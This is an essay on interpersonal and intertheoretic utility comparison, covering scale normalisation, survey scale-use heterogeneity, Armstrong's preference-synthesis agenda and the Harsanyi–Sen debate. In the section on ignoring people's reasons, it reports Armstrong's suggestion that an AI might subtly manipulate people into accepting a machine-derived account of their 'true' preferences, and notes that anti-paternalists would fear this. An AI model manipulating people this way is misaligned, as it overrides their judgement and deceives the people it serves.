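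Measuring in dollars solves the puzzle because a dollar means the same in both cases. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that a shared unit like this can resolve uncertainty about facts but not moral uncertainty. He imagines choosing between one human and two elephants, and assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human.

In the factual version, a single utility function measures pleasure by the activity of certain neurons. The human scores 1, and we don't yet know whether the two elephants together would score 0.5 or 2. Their expected score is 1.25, so we should choose the elephants, and there is no parallel argument for switching back to the human.

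In the moral version, we know all the facts but not whether to count animals equally or in proportion to their neurons. The numbers look the same, but they now come from two utility functions, each with its own arbitrary unit. If we multiply the neuron-counting function by 1,000, the human's expected value is 500.5 and the elephants' is 251. Tomasik concludes that we shouldn't average moral weights at all. He prefers to imagine factions within his mind that bargain over how to divide his resources.

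The problem can arise even within one person's preferences, without animals or moral theories. Tomasik quotes an example by Alex Mennen, in which you prefer C to B and B to A. You think the gap between A and C is equally likely to be two or ten times the gap between A and B. You can have B for certain, or a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If you set A to 0 and B to 1, the lottery has the higher expected utility, 1.2 compared with 1. If you instead set A to 0 and C to 1, B has the higher expected utility, 0.3 compared with 0.2.

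In all these cases, two functions can agree about two outcomes but not a third. In the chicken example, we can set the value of helping nobody to 0 on both views. We can then set the value of helping either the human or the chicken to 1 on both views, but we can't do this for the human and the chicken at once. We need a reason to say which value is shared.

Sometimes there is a good shared reference point. If we are unsure how much chickens feel, we should fix the value of human experience, because learning about chickens' brains won't change how much a human's pain hurts. But if two parties to a joint decision each fix the value of their own experience, they may have no common scale. Suppose a human and an intelligent alien each think the other's feelings are equally likely to be half or twice as intense as their own. Each would then value the other's feelings at 1.25 times their own. Neither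 need be making a mistake, since each knows only their own feelings directly.

If the uncertainty is about what matters, the two theories must share something that can serve as a reference point. *Intertheoretic value comparison* argues that some classes of theories share principles strong enough to make them comparable, contrary to sceptics who think rival theories can't be compared. For example, two theories might agree completely about why pain is bad and differ only over whether breaking a promise is also bad in itself. It is then reasonable to give pain the same value under both. It is harder to see what could serve as a reference point for theories as different as Kantianism and utilitarianism.

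### The smallest noticeable difference

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a more general reference point in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." On this view, the smallest improvement Ann can notice counts as much as the smallest Ben can notice.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that ordinary choices can reveal this unit. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a person is indifferent between any number of grains and one more. Yet the same person isn't indifferent between no sugar and a spoonful. Their indifference is therefore not transitive, contrary to the usual axioms. We can describe such a person by a utility function u and a threshold δ, where they prefer x to y only if

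u(x) − u(y) > δ

Multiplying u by ten also multiplies δ by ten, so u/δ doesn't depend on the original unit.

The main axiom, Consistency, concerns changes to one person's goods while everyone else's stay the same. Society must prefer the change if that person does, and must have no preference if that person has none. Society has its own threshold, δ₀. Raising Ann's utility by exactly her threshold must therefore raise the social value by exactly δ₀, whatever Ben has, and likewise for Ben. For outcomes that are a whole number of thresholds apart for each person, this gives

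W = δ₀(u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ) + c

Harsanyi's theorem yielded a weighted sum without saying what the weights were, whereas this axiom yields both.

Ng had reached the same formula in 1975 from a different axiom, which is roughly that x is socially better than y if nobody prefers y to x and at least half the people prefer x to y. Argenziano and Gilboa object that society would then have to approve of taking a cent from one person, who doesn't notice, to give another a noticeable benefit. They think this feels like deception. Ng replies that doing this would increase their own sum too.

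Ng also points out that Consistency is plausible only if people care about nothing but their own goods. If Ben's smoke bothers Ann, society shouldn't simply follow his preferences about cigarettes. Ann and Ben's choice between the five options affects both of them, so Consistency doesn't apply to it. Ng suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods, but acknowledges that consumer choices alone would then not provide enough evidence.

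The unit gives more weight to people who discriminate more finely. If Ann can distinguish 20 steps between B and A, and Ben 30 between A and B, then r is 1.5 and B wins. Argenziano and Gilboa think this often matches common moral judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between a parking space and the door, while another driver may not. An extra dollar makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving but not to someone who spends $500 a day.

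They admit that the result can also seem outrageous. If a connoisseur and a novice share a fine wine and a poor one, the connoisseur gets the fine wine because only the connoisseur can taste much difference. They answer that taste can develop. In a two-period model, it can be worth giving the novice some of the fine wine now so that both people enjoy it later. But a novice who can't learn would still get the poor wine, and a person whose senses or moods were dulled by illness would count for less in every decision.

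The unit is also less definite than it looks. Psychologists usually count a difference as noticeable if people detect it 75% of the time. Raising that standard to 90% would change r if Ann's and Ben's thresholds responded differently. It is also unclear whether noticeable steps are equal in size, even for one person. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* asks how anyone could know that the step from weightlessness to a barely noticeable weight equals the step from there to a slightly heavier one. Unless we can answer that, we have little reason to assume that Ann's steps equal Ben's.

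### Exact symmetry

*A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) covers a case that is easy even without a reference outcome, in which two equally probable functions turn into each other when we swap some of the options. If we remove X and Y, Ann's function gives A, M and B the values 1, 0.55 and 0, and Ben's gives them 0, 0.55 and 1, so swapping A and B turns each function into the other. If we know nothing else about Ann and Ben, any argument for giving her more weight works equally well for him, so r must be 1 and they should choose M. Range normalisation and all the measures of spread also give r = 1.

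The condition that we know nothing else is important. Tomasik's elephants are symmetrical too: if we double the neuron-counting function, it gives the human 2 and the elephants 1, while the other view gives the human 1 and the elephants 2. With equal credences, the choice is a tie, as it is under range normalisation. But somebody with a good reason to fix the human's value at 1 on both views would still prefer the elephants, by 1.25 to 1.

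Exact symmetry is also rare, and symmetry alone doesn't determine what to do if the probabilities are 49% and 51%. Armstrong tries to extend the argument to any two functions that can be rescaled to have the same list of values in a different order. In his example, both functions assign the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 to five strategies, but they match values to strategies differently. He suggests treating them as a single function, combined with uncertainty about which strategy leads to which result. That is ordinary factual uncertainty, so the agent can multiply each function by its probability and add the results.

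Owen Cotton-Barratt suspected that this argument relies on a hidden assumption. He thought it might lie in how Armstrong matches strategies with results, and that a different matching would give different advice. Armstrong correctly replied that every matching gives the same advice. But the argument does seem to assume something else, that a result worth 3.5 on one function matters as much as a result worth 3.5 on the other. If everything mattered ten times as much under the second function, its values would be −10, 5, 20, 30 and 35, and no reordering would make them match the first function's values.

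## Why the valuations were chosen, and what that changes

People arrive at numbers in different ways, so equal numbers may not represent equally important things. If that is right, we cannot choose the correct transformation of a utility function from the numbers alone. We first have to find out why people chose each valuation.

Ann assigns 55 to M, 100 to A and 0 to B. So far, the 55 has represented her choices between lotteries, but she could have reached it in several other ways.

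| Origin of the 55 | What it measures | Is an affine correction enough? | What else we need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent between M and a 55% chance of A | Where M lies between B and A in her gambles | Yes | How much the gap between A and B matters to her compared with Ben's gap |
| She rated M on a fixed scale from 0 to 100 | How good M seems to her, given her way of using the scale | Only if she differs from other people by a shift and a stretch | How she rates things that are the same for everyone |
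| She would pay $55 for M | What else she would give up for it | Only for small sums | How much money matters to her, and how quickly that rises as she spends |
| M beats 55% of the options on a long list | Order | No | The sizes of the gaps |
| She guessed how good M is for other people | Her beliefs about them | No | Whom she had in mind, and how well she knows them |
| She picked a number that would sway the result | Her beliefs about the rule and other people's reports | No | What she would have reported if it had no influence |

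Correcting Ann's prices can require a curve. If $55 is a small amount to her, multiplying her prices by the value of a dollar to her is enough. But if she has only $150 and the value of money to her is its logarithm, paying $55 reduces her utility by only 42% as much as paying $100, because each dollar matters more to her when she has fewer left. M therefore belongs at 0.42 on her scale instead of 0.55. With Ben's function unchanged, no value of r gives M the highest sum.

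A number that is a guess about other people needs a different remedy. Suppose Ann doesn't mind which option wins, and her 55 for M is her estimate of how good M is for Ben. Adding it to Ben's own number counts him twice. Rescaling her estimate can't make it measure her own interests, but if she knows Ben well, we could use it to check his number.

### What a large number may record

Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten moved the highest raw sum from A to B, so it matters why his numbers might be large. Suppose the five options are flats that he and Ann might share, and he reports 200 for B. He may use a wheelchair, and B may be the only flat with a lift. He may give enormous scores to everything he likes. If the 200 is the amount he would pay, he may be rich. Or he may believe, wrongly, that B has a garden.

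If the sum should reflect how much is at stake for each person, we should count Ben's need for a lift in full, divide out his habit of giving high scores, and adjust for his wealth. His false belief is harder to handle, because his scale may be fine. We still need his valuation of B without a garden, and the simplest way to get it is to tell him there isn't one and ask again.

Sometimes no transformation of the numbers can make the correction. On his original scale, Ben gives X and Y 10 each. Suppose he likes X only because he thinks it is quiet, and would give it 2 if he knew about the nightclub downstairs. Any transformation, affine or not, turns equal numbers into equal numbers, so lowering X alone requires knowing Ben's reasons for the scores.

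### How differently people use the same scale

Survey researchers have studied scoring habits for decades because they can reverse a comparison. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from Amartya Sen. Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state but also the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with terrible medical facilities, has one of the lowest. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala. Taken at face value, these reports would make the United States the least healthy of the three. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, a study from Qatar, similarly notes that what a Yemeni calls a moderate economy may look like destitution to a Kuwaiti.

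King and colleagues propose a remedy called the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whom people rate on the same scale as themselves. They asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The vignettes described five people without clean drinking water, ranging from Alison, whose neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win, to Moses, who can't vote and suffers in silence.

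Moses has the same amount of say no matter who reads about him, so different ratings of him show that people use the scale differently. This assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for Moses as for themselves, and that everyone understands his situation the same way, apart from random error.

If a person gives themselves y, a low vignette z₁ and a high one z₂, a simple version of the correction is

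(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

This is the affine transformation that two reference outcomes determine. Suppose Ann rates herself 50 and the two vignettes 20 and 80, while Ben rates himself 70 and the vignettes 60 and 90. Ann's corrected level is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.33, so he has less say than she does even though he rates himself higher.

King and colleagues tried the vignettes on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. These were pilot surveys in a few provinces, so they are weak evidence of the size of the national difference. The correction also recorded only where people placed themselves among the vignettes, which is enough to rank people but not to add up their gains and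 losses.

The economist Angus Deaton has objected that people may be unable to imagine a life unlike their own, or may fill in missing details from their own circumstances. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) therefore added questions unrelated to anyone's life. They asked 3,358 American online workers to rate 33 aspects of their own lives on a slider from 0 to 100, and to answer 18 calibration questions, each of which should have the same true answer for everyone. Nine were vignettes and nine were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is.

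People who gave the visual items higher ratings also tended to rate their own lives higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but a shade of grey has no bearing on how well a life is going, so this is good evidence that scoring habits affect the answers. The correlation for the vignettes was 0.39, but the problem Deaton described may account for some of it.

Benjamin and colleagues found that each person's ratings are roughly an affine transformation of the average person's. A "shifter" moves them up or down, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or compresses them around about 60. The shifter has a standard deviation of 7.87 points, and 95% of stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6. If the average person rates something 80, a person with no shift would rate it 68 with a stretcher of 0.4 and 92 with a stretcher of 1.6.

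An older remedy is to standardise each person's answers, as variance normalisation does. Benjamin and colleagues object that this confuses habits of answering with real differences between people, just as stretching everyone's answers to the full range would.

Their own correction matters more for some questions than for others. It hardly changed how life satisfaction relates to income, marriage, religion and other characteristics, but it changed several of these relationships for anxiety. This is because people's use of the scale differs more around 55, the average answer about being free of anxiety, than around 70, the average for life satisfaction. The variance in reported well-being fell by more than half, but about four-fifths of that fall came from removing random errors in people's answers and the rest from correcting their use of the scale.

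The method doesn't yet help two people who must make a decision together. Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individuals, since this means dividing by a stretcher that even 18 questions measure badly, with an average standard error of 0.27. Suppose Ben uses the scale exactly as Ann does, so r should be 1. Overestimating his stretcher by one standard error would lower r to 0.79 and A would win, while underestimating it by as much would raise r to 1.37 and B would win.

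The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) presents two very favourable reviews of the paper, which is still a working version. One reviewer, Caspar Kaiser, wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

Affine corrections also assume that people use the scale linearly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found only mild curvature in experiments, then replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers to test how much this mattered. The direction of effects on well-being was remarkably robust, but their relative sizes were not, even with mild curvature. The paper's questions offered between three and eleven possible answers, so some left little room to express strength.

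This is a problem for aggregation, which depends on relative sizes. Raising both Ann's and Ben's functions to the power 1.2, a fairly gentle curve, lowers M from 0.55 to 0.49, and M no longer ranks first.

Barrington Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few values on the scale, such as its ends and its middle. Less educated people do this more often, and so, to a lesser extent, do poorer people. Rounding this way gives different levels of satisfaction the same number, so no transformation can separate them afterwards. Barrington Leigh instead modelled the rounding and the underlying satisfaction together, and concluded that earlier work had underestimated how much extra income contributes to life satisfaction.

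Consistency within a set of numbers doesn't help much either. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compared an online index with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. The indicators within each source fitted together closely, but the countries' relative positions matched only modestly between the two sources.

### Concern that counts twice

A valuation may already include somebody else's interests. Suppose the numbers used so far describe only Ann's and Ben's own interests, but Ann also cares about Ben's interests half as much as her own. Her numbers become 1 for A, 0.825 for M and 0.5 for B. When we add Ben's, the totals are 1, 1.375 and 1.5, so B wins instead of the compromise, M. Ann's concern for Ben makes his interests count one and a half times, while hers count once.

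Range normalisation doesn't solve this. It puts Ann's worst options, X and Y, back at 0, but B still wins by 1.33 to 1.32. To undo the double counting, we have to know how much of her 0.825 for M is about herself.

When two people care about each other, each person's utility depends on the other's. If two lovers care only about each other's utility, and count it in full, any pair of equal numbers is consistent with their preferences. Requiring that the weights each person gives to others add up to less than one ensures that the equations for their utilities have a single solution, but that solution may seem unfair.

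Suppose four of five siblings give each of the others' utilities a weight of 0.1, and the eldest gives each a weight of 0.2. If we solve the equations and add up the five utilities, the eldest's own interests get only 11/12 of the weight of each other sibling's, because the eldest is more generous.

One remedy is to let people care about each other's own interests but not about each other's concern for others. This removes the circularity, but it only raises the eldest's share to 14/15. To give everyone equal weight, we have to remove concern for others from the utility functions before adding them.

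Someone could reply that caring about a person includes caring about what they care about, and that the eldest loses nothing, because helping the others is what the eldest wants. This seems right if the siblings' happiness makes the eldest's life better. It is less convincing if the eldest merely thinks the siblings ought to do well. That is a judgement about how to treat the siblings, and their interests are already counted when we add up everyone's.

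Preferences about other people can also be hostile or controlling. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers three ways to deal with them. Adding all preferences together could give a majority too much power over how others live. Removing all preferences about others would also remove the wish that everyone should have basic rights. He leans towards removing only preferences that others should suffer. He thinks most people might accept this because they tend to care more about running their own lives than about controlling other people's. But he admits that these preferences are hard to isolate. For example, wanting higher status is difficult to separate from wanting others to have less.

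### Letting a person's own views set the weights

People also have opinions about their own preferences. In 2019, Armstrong gave these opinions a central role in his research agenda for turning one person's contradictory preferences into a utility function.

Armstrong starts with the "partial preference", which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. It exists in a person's mental model of the world and has a weight that reflects its intensity. He looks inside the mind because behaviour alone can't show what somebody wants unless we already know how rational they are. To find preferences that a person isn't currently thinking about, he would use short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind.

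The procedure then has three main steps:

- Group similar partial preferences and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, with less weight for preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
- Normalise the results and add them, so that compromises between conflicting preferences can emerge.
- Adjust the weights according to the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as wanting to be more generous.

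A meta-preference doesn't necessarily override other preferences. For example, a vague wish to be more conventional wouldn't outweigh a strong love for an unsuitable person. Meta-preferences can also apply to the procedure itself, for instance if someone wants simple principles to count for more.

Suppose Ann's and Ben's functions already share a common scale, but 40% of every gap in Ann's function comes from envy of Ben. She wishes she were less envious, and this wish is strong enough to halve the weight of her envy. All her gaps then shrink by a fifth, so r rises from 1 to 1.25 and B wins instead of M. Range normalisation would stretch her function back to its old range and cancel the change she wanted.

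The first step, giving less weight to unfamiliar situations, resembles a suggestion in *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*. The suggestion is about the puzzle in which C was either two or ten times as far above A as B was, and the best choice depended on which gap we held fixed. If you choose between A and B all the time but have hardly thought about C, your uncertainty is probably about C, so it makes sense to hold the gap between A and B fixed, which favours the lottery. The suggestion doesn't help if B is unfamiliar too.

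Armstrong would correct false beliefs but not bad values. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the procedure would count their wish for happiness and respect and steer them away from that person. But a bigot's utility function would remain bigoted unless the bigot had other preferences that conflicted with the bigotry.

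The agenda explains why two equally intense desires might deserve different weights, which no rule based on range or variance can do. But it is far from a working method. It requires us to identify a thought such as "I wish I were rich" within a brain, and Armstrong accepts that we construct the resulting utility function rather than discover it. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent, and working through the example led him to suspect there is a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. The agenda also covers only one person, so it doesn't show how to compare Ann's finished function with Ben's.

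*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, more radically, that we shouldn't treat preferences as basic, either when we describe people or when we decide what an AI system ought to do. If that's right, even a perfect synthesis of Ann's preferences would leave open what those preferences are based on and whether to act on them.

### The case for not asking why

There is a good case for ignoring people's reasons. When someone's numbers are large enough to decide a raw sum, we could ask why they are so large, but the answer would be hard to check. Anyone can claim an intense need. Once a good reason earns extra weight, people have an incentive to invent one, and those who are articulate will do better than those who aren't. (False reports can influence rules based on numbers too, as voters know.)

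*VNM expected utility theory* gives a different reason for ignoring motives. It argues that normalising everyone's utilities distributes power over a decision, not well-being. If that is the purpose, Ben's motives matter no more than a voter's motives do when ballots are counted.

Inquiry also gives power to whoever conducts it, since they must decide whether Ben's 200 reflects a habit or a need, and whether Ann's wish to be less envious is sincere. Armstrong notes that people tend to reject any account of their "true" preferences that a machine presents to them. He suggests that, if the account seems safe enough, we might want an AI system to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. An opponent of paternalism would fear such manipulation, and a rule that gives everyone the same range avoids it.

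But ignoring reasons also means treating Ben's need for a lift like a taste for high ceilings, and leaving his mistake about the garden uncorrected. Sharing power equally may be fairest when people distrust each other, but it is a poor way for a doctor to decide which of two patients needs a bed more, or for a family whose members know each other well to make a decision.

Some corrections seem easy to defend even to someone worried about paternalism. If we tell Ben that B has no garden and ask him again, the valuation is still his. Calibration questions don't require anyone to judge his motives either, although they would have to become much more precise before we could use them to correct one person's numbers. Deciding how much his need for a lift should count against Ann's reasons for wanting A is different, because he and Ann could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact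 about the flats and each other.

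## Arbitrary transformation functions

Converting the prices Ann would pay into a measure of how much she stood to gain required a nonlinear function, because each dollar mattered more to her as she ran out of money. Nobody could have identified the right function from the prices alone. Survey researchers have the same problem with answers on a scale from 0 to 10, as do engineers who combine the scores of several reward models.

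In general, we have to choose an increasing function φ for each person, apply it to that person's utilities, and rank each option x by the sum

φ₁(u₁(x)) + φ₂(u₂(x)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x))

If we allow only affine transformations, we have to choose one positive multiplier for each person, since added constants don't affect which option has the highest sum. With arbitrary transformations, we have to choose a whole curve for each person, and fixing its endpoints doesn't determine the rest.

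Suppose Ann's and Ben's utility functions both run from 0 to 1, and only Ann's may need a nonlinear transformation. A and B each score 1 whatever that transformation is, and M scores 0.55 plus Ann's transformed utility for M. M therefore wins only if her transformed utility for M exceeds 0.45.

| Ann's curve | Her value for M | Total for M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.30 | 0.85 | A or B (tied) |
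| Straight line | 0.55 | 1.10 | M |
| Square root | 0.74 | 1.29 | M |

All three curves map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so Ann's endpoints don't determine which to use. If we raise her utility to a power, M stops winning once the exponent passes about 1.34.

Changing Ben's relative weight r can't always offset the effect of the curve. Let a be Ann's transformed value for M and b be Ben's. M beats A when r is above (1 − a)/b, and it beats B when r is below a/(1 − b). Some r meets both conditions only if a + b is greater than 1, so if the curves make a + b equal to 1 or less, the compromise M can't beat both A and B at any weight.

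### What survives if nobody knows the curve

Suppose we know that equal numbers mean equal levels of utility for Ann and Ben, but not how much each increase in the numbers is worth. Then the same unknown, strictly increasing function φ applies to both of them. To compare two options, we list each option's values from lowest to highest. If one list is at least as high as the other at every position and higher in at least one, its option has the higher sum of transformed values for any such φ, because φ preserves the order at each position.

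No other comparison holds for every φ. Suppose one list has a lower value than the other at some position. We can pick a level between the two values and let φ rise steeply there and hardly at all elsewhere. The sum then depends almost entirely on how many people are above that level, and the option with the lower value at that position has fewer of them. If each list is lower than the other at some position, either option can have the larger sum, depending on φ.

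A and B both have the list 0, 1, so they tie under every φ. X has the list 0, 0.5, so A ranks above it, even though Ben prefers X. M has the list 0.55, 0.55. Its lowest value is higher than A's and its highest value is lower, so M could rank above or below A.

We can say more if φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, so a gain counts for less when a person is already well off. We then compare running totals: the lowest value, the sum of the two lowest, and so on. An option is at least as good under every increasing concave function exactly when none of its running totals is lower. M's running totals are 0.55 and 1.10, and A's are 0 and 1, so M is better under every such function. Concavity means that φ(0.55) is at least 55% of the way from φ(0) to φ(1), so if we set φ(0) to 0 and φ(1) to 1, M scores at least 1.10 and A scores 1.

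If Ann and Ben both valued M at 0.45, M's running totals would be 0.45 and 0.90, and knowing that φ is concave would no longer be enough to determine the winner. A would win if φ were nearly straight, and M would win if φ were strongly curved.

We can rank fewer pairs of options if each person has a separate unknown function. Whenever Ann prefers one option and Ben the other, we can make either option win by stretching the gap between them for the person who prefers it, so we can rank two options only when one Pareto dominates the other. But an unknown multiplier for each person has the same effect, as we saw when changing r moved the choice from A to B. So if we already don't know the multipliers, not knowing the shapes of the functions doesn't make two options any harder to compare.

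The shape still matters when we ask which of several options could come first. Suppose again that both people value M at 0.45. If we know that both scales are straight, M can't have the highest sum for any r, although none of the other four options Pareto-dominates it. A coin toss between A and B does Pareto-dominate M, because it is worth 0.5 to each person. If we don't know the shapes, M can have the highest sum, since both curves might jump just below 0.45. By the same reasoning, so can any option that no other option on the list Pareto-dominates.

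### How reference outcomes limit a curve

Two reference outcomes were enough to determine an affine transformation. No finite number determines a curve, but each one limits where it can go.

Suppose Ann puts a day off at 0.4 and a weekend away at 0.6, and we know that they are worth 0.43 and 0.64 on the common scale. She puts M at 0.55, so its common value must be between 0.43 and 0.64. If Ben's function needs no correction, M wins when its common value is above 0.45, so these limits don't determine whether it wins. A third outcome could settle it. If Ann puts an evening with friends at 0.5 and we know that it is worth 0.5 on the common scale, then M must be worth more than 0.5, so it wins.

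Knowing that the curve is concave narrows the limits much faster. A concave curve can't dip below the straight line between two known points, and it can't rise above the extension of that line beyond them. With only the day off, the weekend and the two endpoints, M's value must then be between about 0.588 and 0.591. (For this particular choice we wouldn't need the reference outcomes, because concavity and the endpoints already put M at 0.55 or higher.)

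This only works between known points. Above the highest reference outcome, an increasing function could rise without limit or barely rise. Everyday outcomes such as days off and colds may therefore determine how somebody values ordinary options but leave their values for catastrophes and utopias almost entirely undetermined.

### Transforming before or after averaging

The order in which we transform utilities and average over a gamble matters for a nonlinear transformation, but not for an affine one. For example, we can apply the square root to a gamble with equal chances of utility 0 and 1. If we transform first, 0 and 1 stay the same and their average is 0.5. If we average first, we get 0.5, and its square root is about 0.71.

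Both orders cause a problem when Ann and Ben decide together. Suppose we use the square root for both of them, and they consider tossing a coin between A and B. If we average before taking the square root, the toss scores 0.71 for each person and 1.41 in total, while A and B each total 1. The toss therefore ranks above both of its possible results, which conflicts with expected utility just as Nash's rule did.

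If we transform first, the toss scores 1, like A and B. An option that gives each person 0.45 for certain scores 1.34, so the group chooses it over the toss. But both people prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each of them, so the group's choice violates the Pareto condition for gambles.

Harsanyi's theorem implies that every nonlinear transformation faces this dilemma, since his premises allow only a sum that is linear in the lottery-based utilities. Anyone who applies such a transformation before adding has to give up the Pareto condition for gambles. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* mentions two views that support giving it up. One is that equality matters in itself, and the other is that people's beliefs about facts deserve less deference than their tastes. Equality bears directly on Ann and Ben, because the toss is certain to leave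 one of them with nothing.

### Is the sum of utilities a sum of well-being?

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, which holds that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up utilities derived from preferences over lotteries, and that these might be a nonlinear function of well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with the square root. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each, and in another, they have 10 and 0. Well-being adds up to 10 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Utilities add up to 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome is better according to the sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

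On the same assumption, M gives Ann and Ben a well-being of only 0.30 each. Its total well-being is about 0.61, so a utilitarian should pick A or B instead. Yet M still has the highest sum of utilities when r is 1.

Sen and Weymark object that a person's choices between gambles may not show the relative sizes of that person's own gains. This objection would remain even if everybody agreed on r. It is separate from the complaint that Harsanyi left the weights open, which Greaves accepts and sets aside.

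Harsanyi never really answered this objection. He replied that if Sen accepted the premises, he would have to judge policies by a weighted sum of these utilities anyway, and that refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He was right that, for a given r, anyone who accepts the premises must choose M, whether or not 0.55 measures how well Ann's life goes. But the objection matters to anyone who starts with numbers for well-being, perhaps from a survey, and wants to know whether Harsanyi has shown that they should simply add those numbers.

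### Greaves's defence of Harsanyi

Greaves first considers why the two sides talked past each other. Harsanyi may have assumed that a quantity means something only if there is a procedure for measuring it, and choices between lotteries supplied one. Sen thought introspection gave him well-being numbers that didn't depend on gambles. Greaves rejects both standards. Physicists can't measure force without relying on mass, yet both terms mean something. And a person who wonders whether the prime minister's house is "blorg" hasn't asked a real question, however strongly they feel they have.

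Her own answer is that before decision theory, the word "well-being" didn't pick out one exact quantity. She compares this to people moving cube-shaped boxes who ask whether a box that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. The movers all know which boxes are bigger, but the way they talk doesn't settle which measure they mean. Similarly, people could agree on which lives were better without having settled how much better.

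On this view, Harsanyi did with "well-being" what physicists did with "mass". Relativity showed that no single quantity had all the properties Newton's followers had attributed to mass, and later textbooks used the word for one of the candidates. If Harsanyi stipulated that differences in well-being match differences in lottery-based utility, he made a vague word precise without contradicting anything already clearly true. Weighted utilitarianism is then true, given his other premises.

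Sen and Weymark could still be right if "well-being" already referred to a scale other than the lottery-based one, so Greaves looks for such a scale. If well-being is just happiness, we could count the distinguishable states of happiness between two conditions, or use whatever physical quantity in the brain happiness depends on. But two conditions at the top of the scale might have many more such states between them than two at the bottom, even if people judged both pairs equally far apart. Preferences between lotteries at least reflect how important a change is to somebody. Greaves also thinks that a scale we can describe only as an arbitrary function of lottery-based utilities is a less natural meaning for "well-being". She presents this part of the argument as tentative.

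Greaves's defence depends on there being no good rival scale, and one rival seems stronger than those above. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a method in which people rank changes instead of gambles. If Ann thinks that moving from B to M would be exactly as good for her as moving from M to A, M is halfway between them, at 0.5. The method doesn't assume that well-being is pleasure or that it adds up over time. If Ann's judgements about changes put M at 0.5 while her gambles put it at 0.55, we can't easily dismiss the difference as a matter of words. Greaves relies on such a judgement when she argues that well-being is more than a ranking, since she counts it as a platitude that $100 helps a person more when they are poor. She could reply that these judgements are too rough to determine a curve, but whether they are is an empirical question.

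Another way to complete Harsanyi's argument is to defend Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which holds that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. Utility would then be a straight-line function of well-being. The philosopher John Broome, who has done much to popularise Harsanyi's theorem, finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. It implies that keeping your current well-being is never better for you than an even chance of doubling it or losing all of it.

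Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument. Suppose two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this implies that the same curve must relate well-being to utility for everyone, so one attitude to risk must be correct for all. Risk neutrality then seems to stand out as the symmetrical choice. This looks like a weak reason, because everyone could just as well share a mild aversion to risk.

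### Correcting a measurement and giving priority

If the shared curve is concave, the sum of utilities gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. A prioritarian applies a curve to well-being for a moral reason, whereas the curve for Ann's prices corrected a measurement.

Measurement curves and priority curves are easy to confuse because the same formula can serve as either. A measurement curve for Ann is a claim about her. It can bend either way, it may differ from Ben's, and evidence about how she arrived at her numbers can refute it. A priority curve is a judgement about how much gains matter at different levels of well-being, and such evidence cannot refute it. It must be the same for everyone, because otherwise it would favour particular people.

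When both curves are needed, we apply the measurement curve first. Suppose evidence shows that Ann overrates middling options and that M is really worth 0.40 to her. M's total falls to 0.95, so a utilitarian now chooses A or B. A prioritarian who applies the square root to the corrected numbers gets 0.63 for Ann and 0.74 for Ben, a total of 1.37, and still chooses M. Their remaining disagreement is moral, since both use the corrected numbers.

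People can also easily give priority to the worse off twice. If lottery-based utility is the square root of well-being, adding up these utilities already favours the worse off. Someone who mistakes Ann's utility of 0.55 for her well-being and applies another square root ends up using the fourth root of well-being. M's well-being of 0.30 then becomes 0.74, which gives far more priority than they intended.

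Prioritarianism also requires a common zero, unlike a plain sum. Suppose we add 1 to all of Ben's numbers. Without a curve, every total rises by 1 and M still has the highest. With the square root, A scores 1 + 1 = 2 and M scores 0.74 + 1.24 = 1.98, so A is chosen instead. Ben now appears to be well off under every option, so his gains count for less. A prioritarian who gets the zero wrong can therefore neglect the people the curve was supposed to help.

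### Reversing comparisons of happiness

Economists who study happiness surveys have argued for years about the function that turns how happy somebody is into a survey answer. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) and other work in the field call it a "reporting function". Everyone assumes that it increases, but its shape is unknown.

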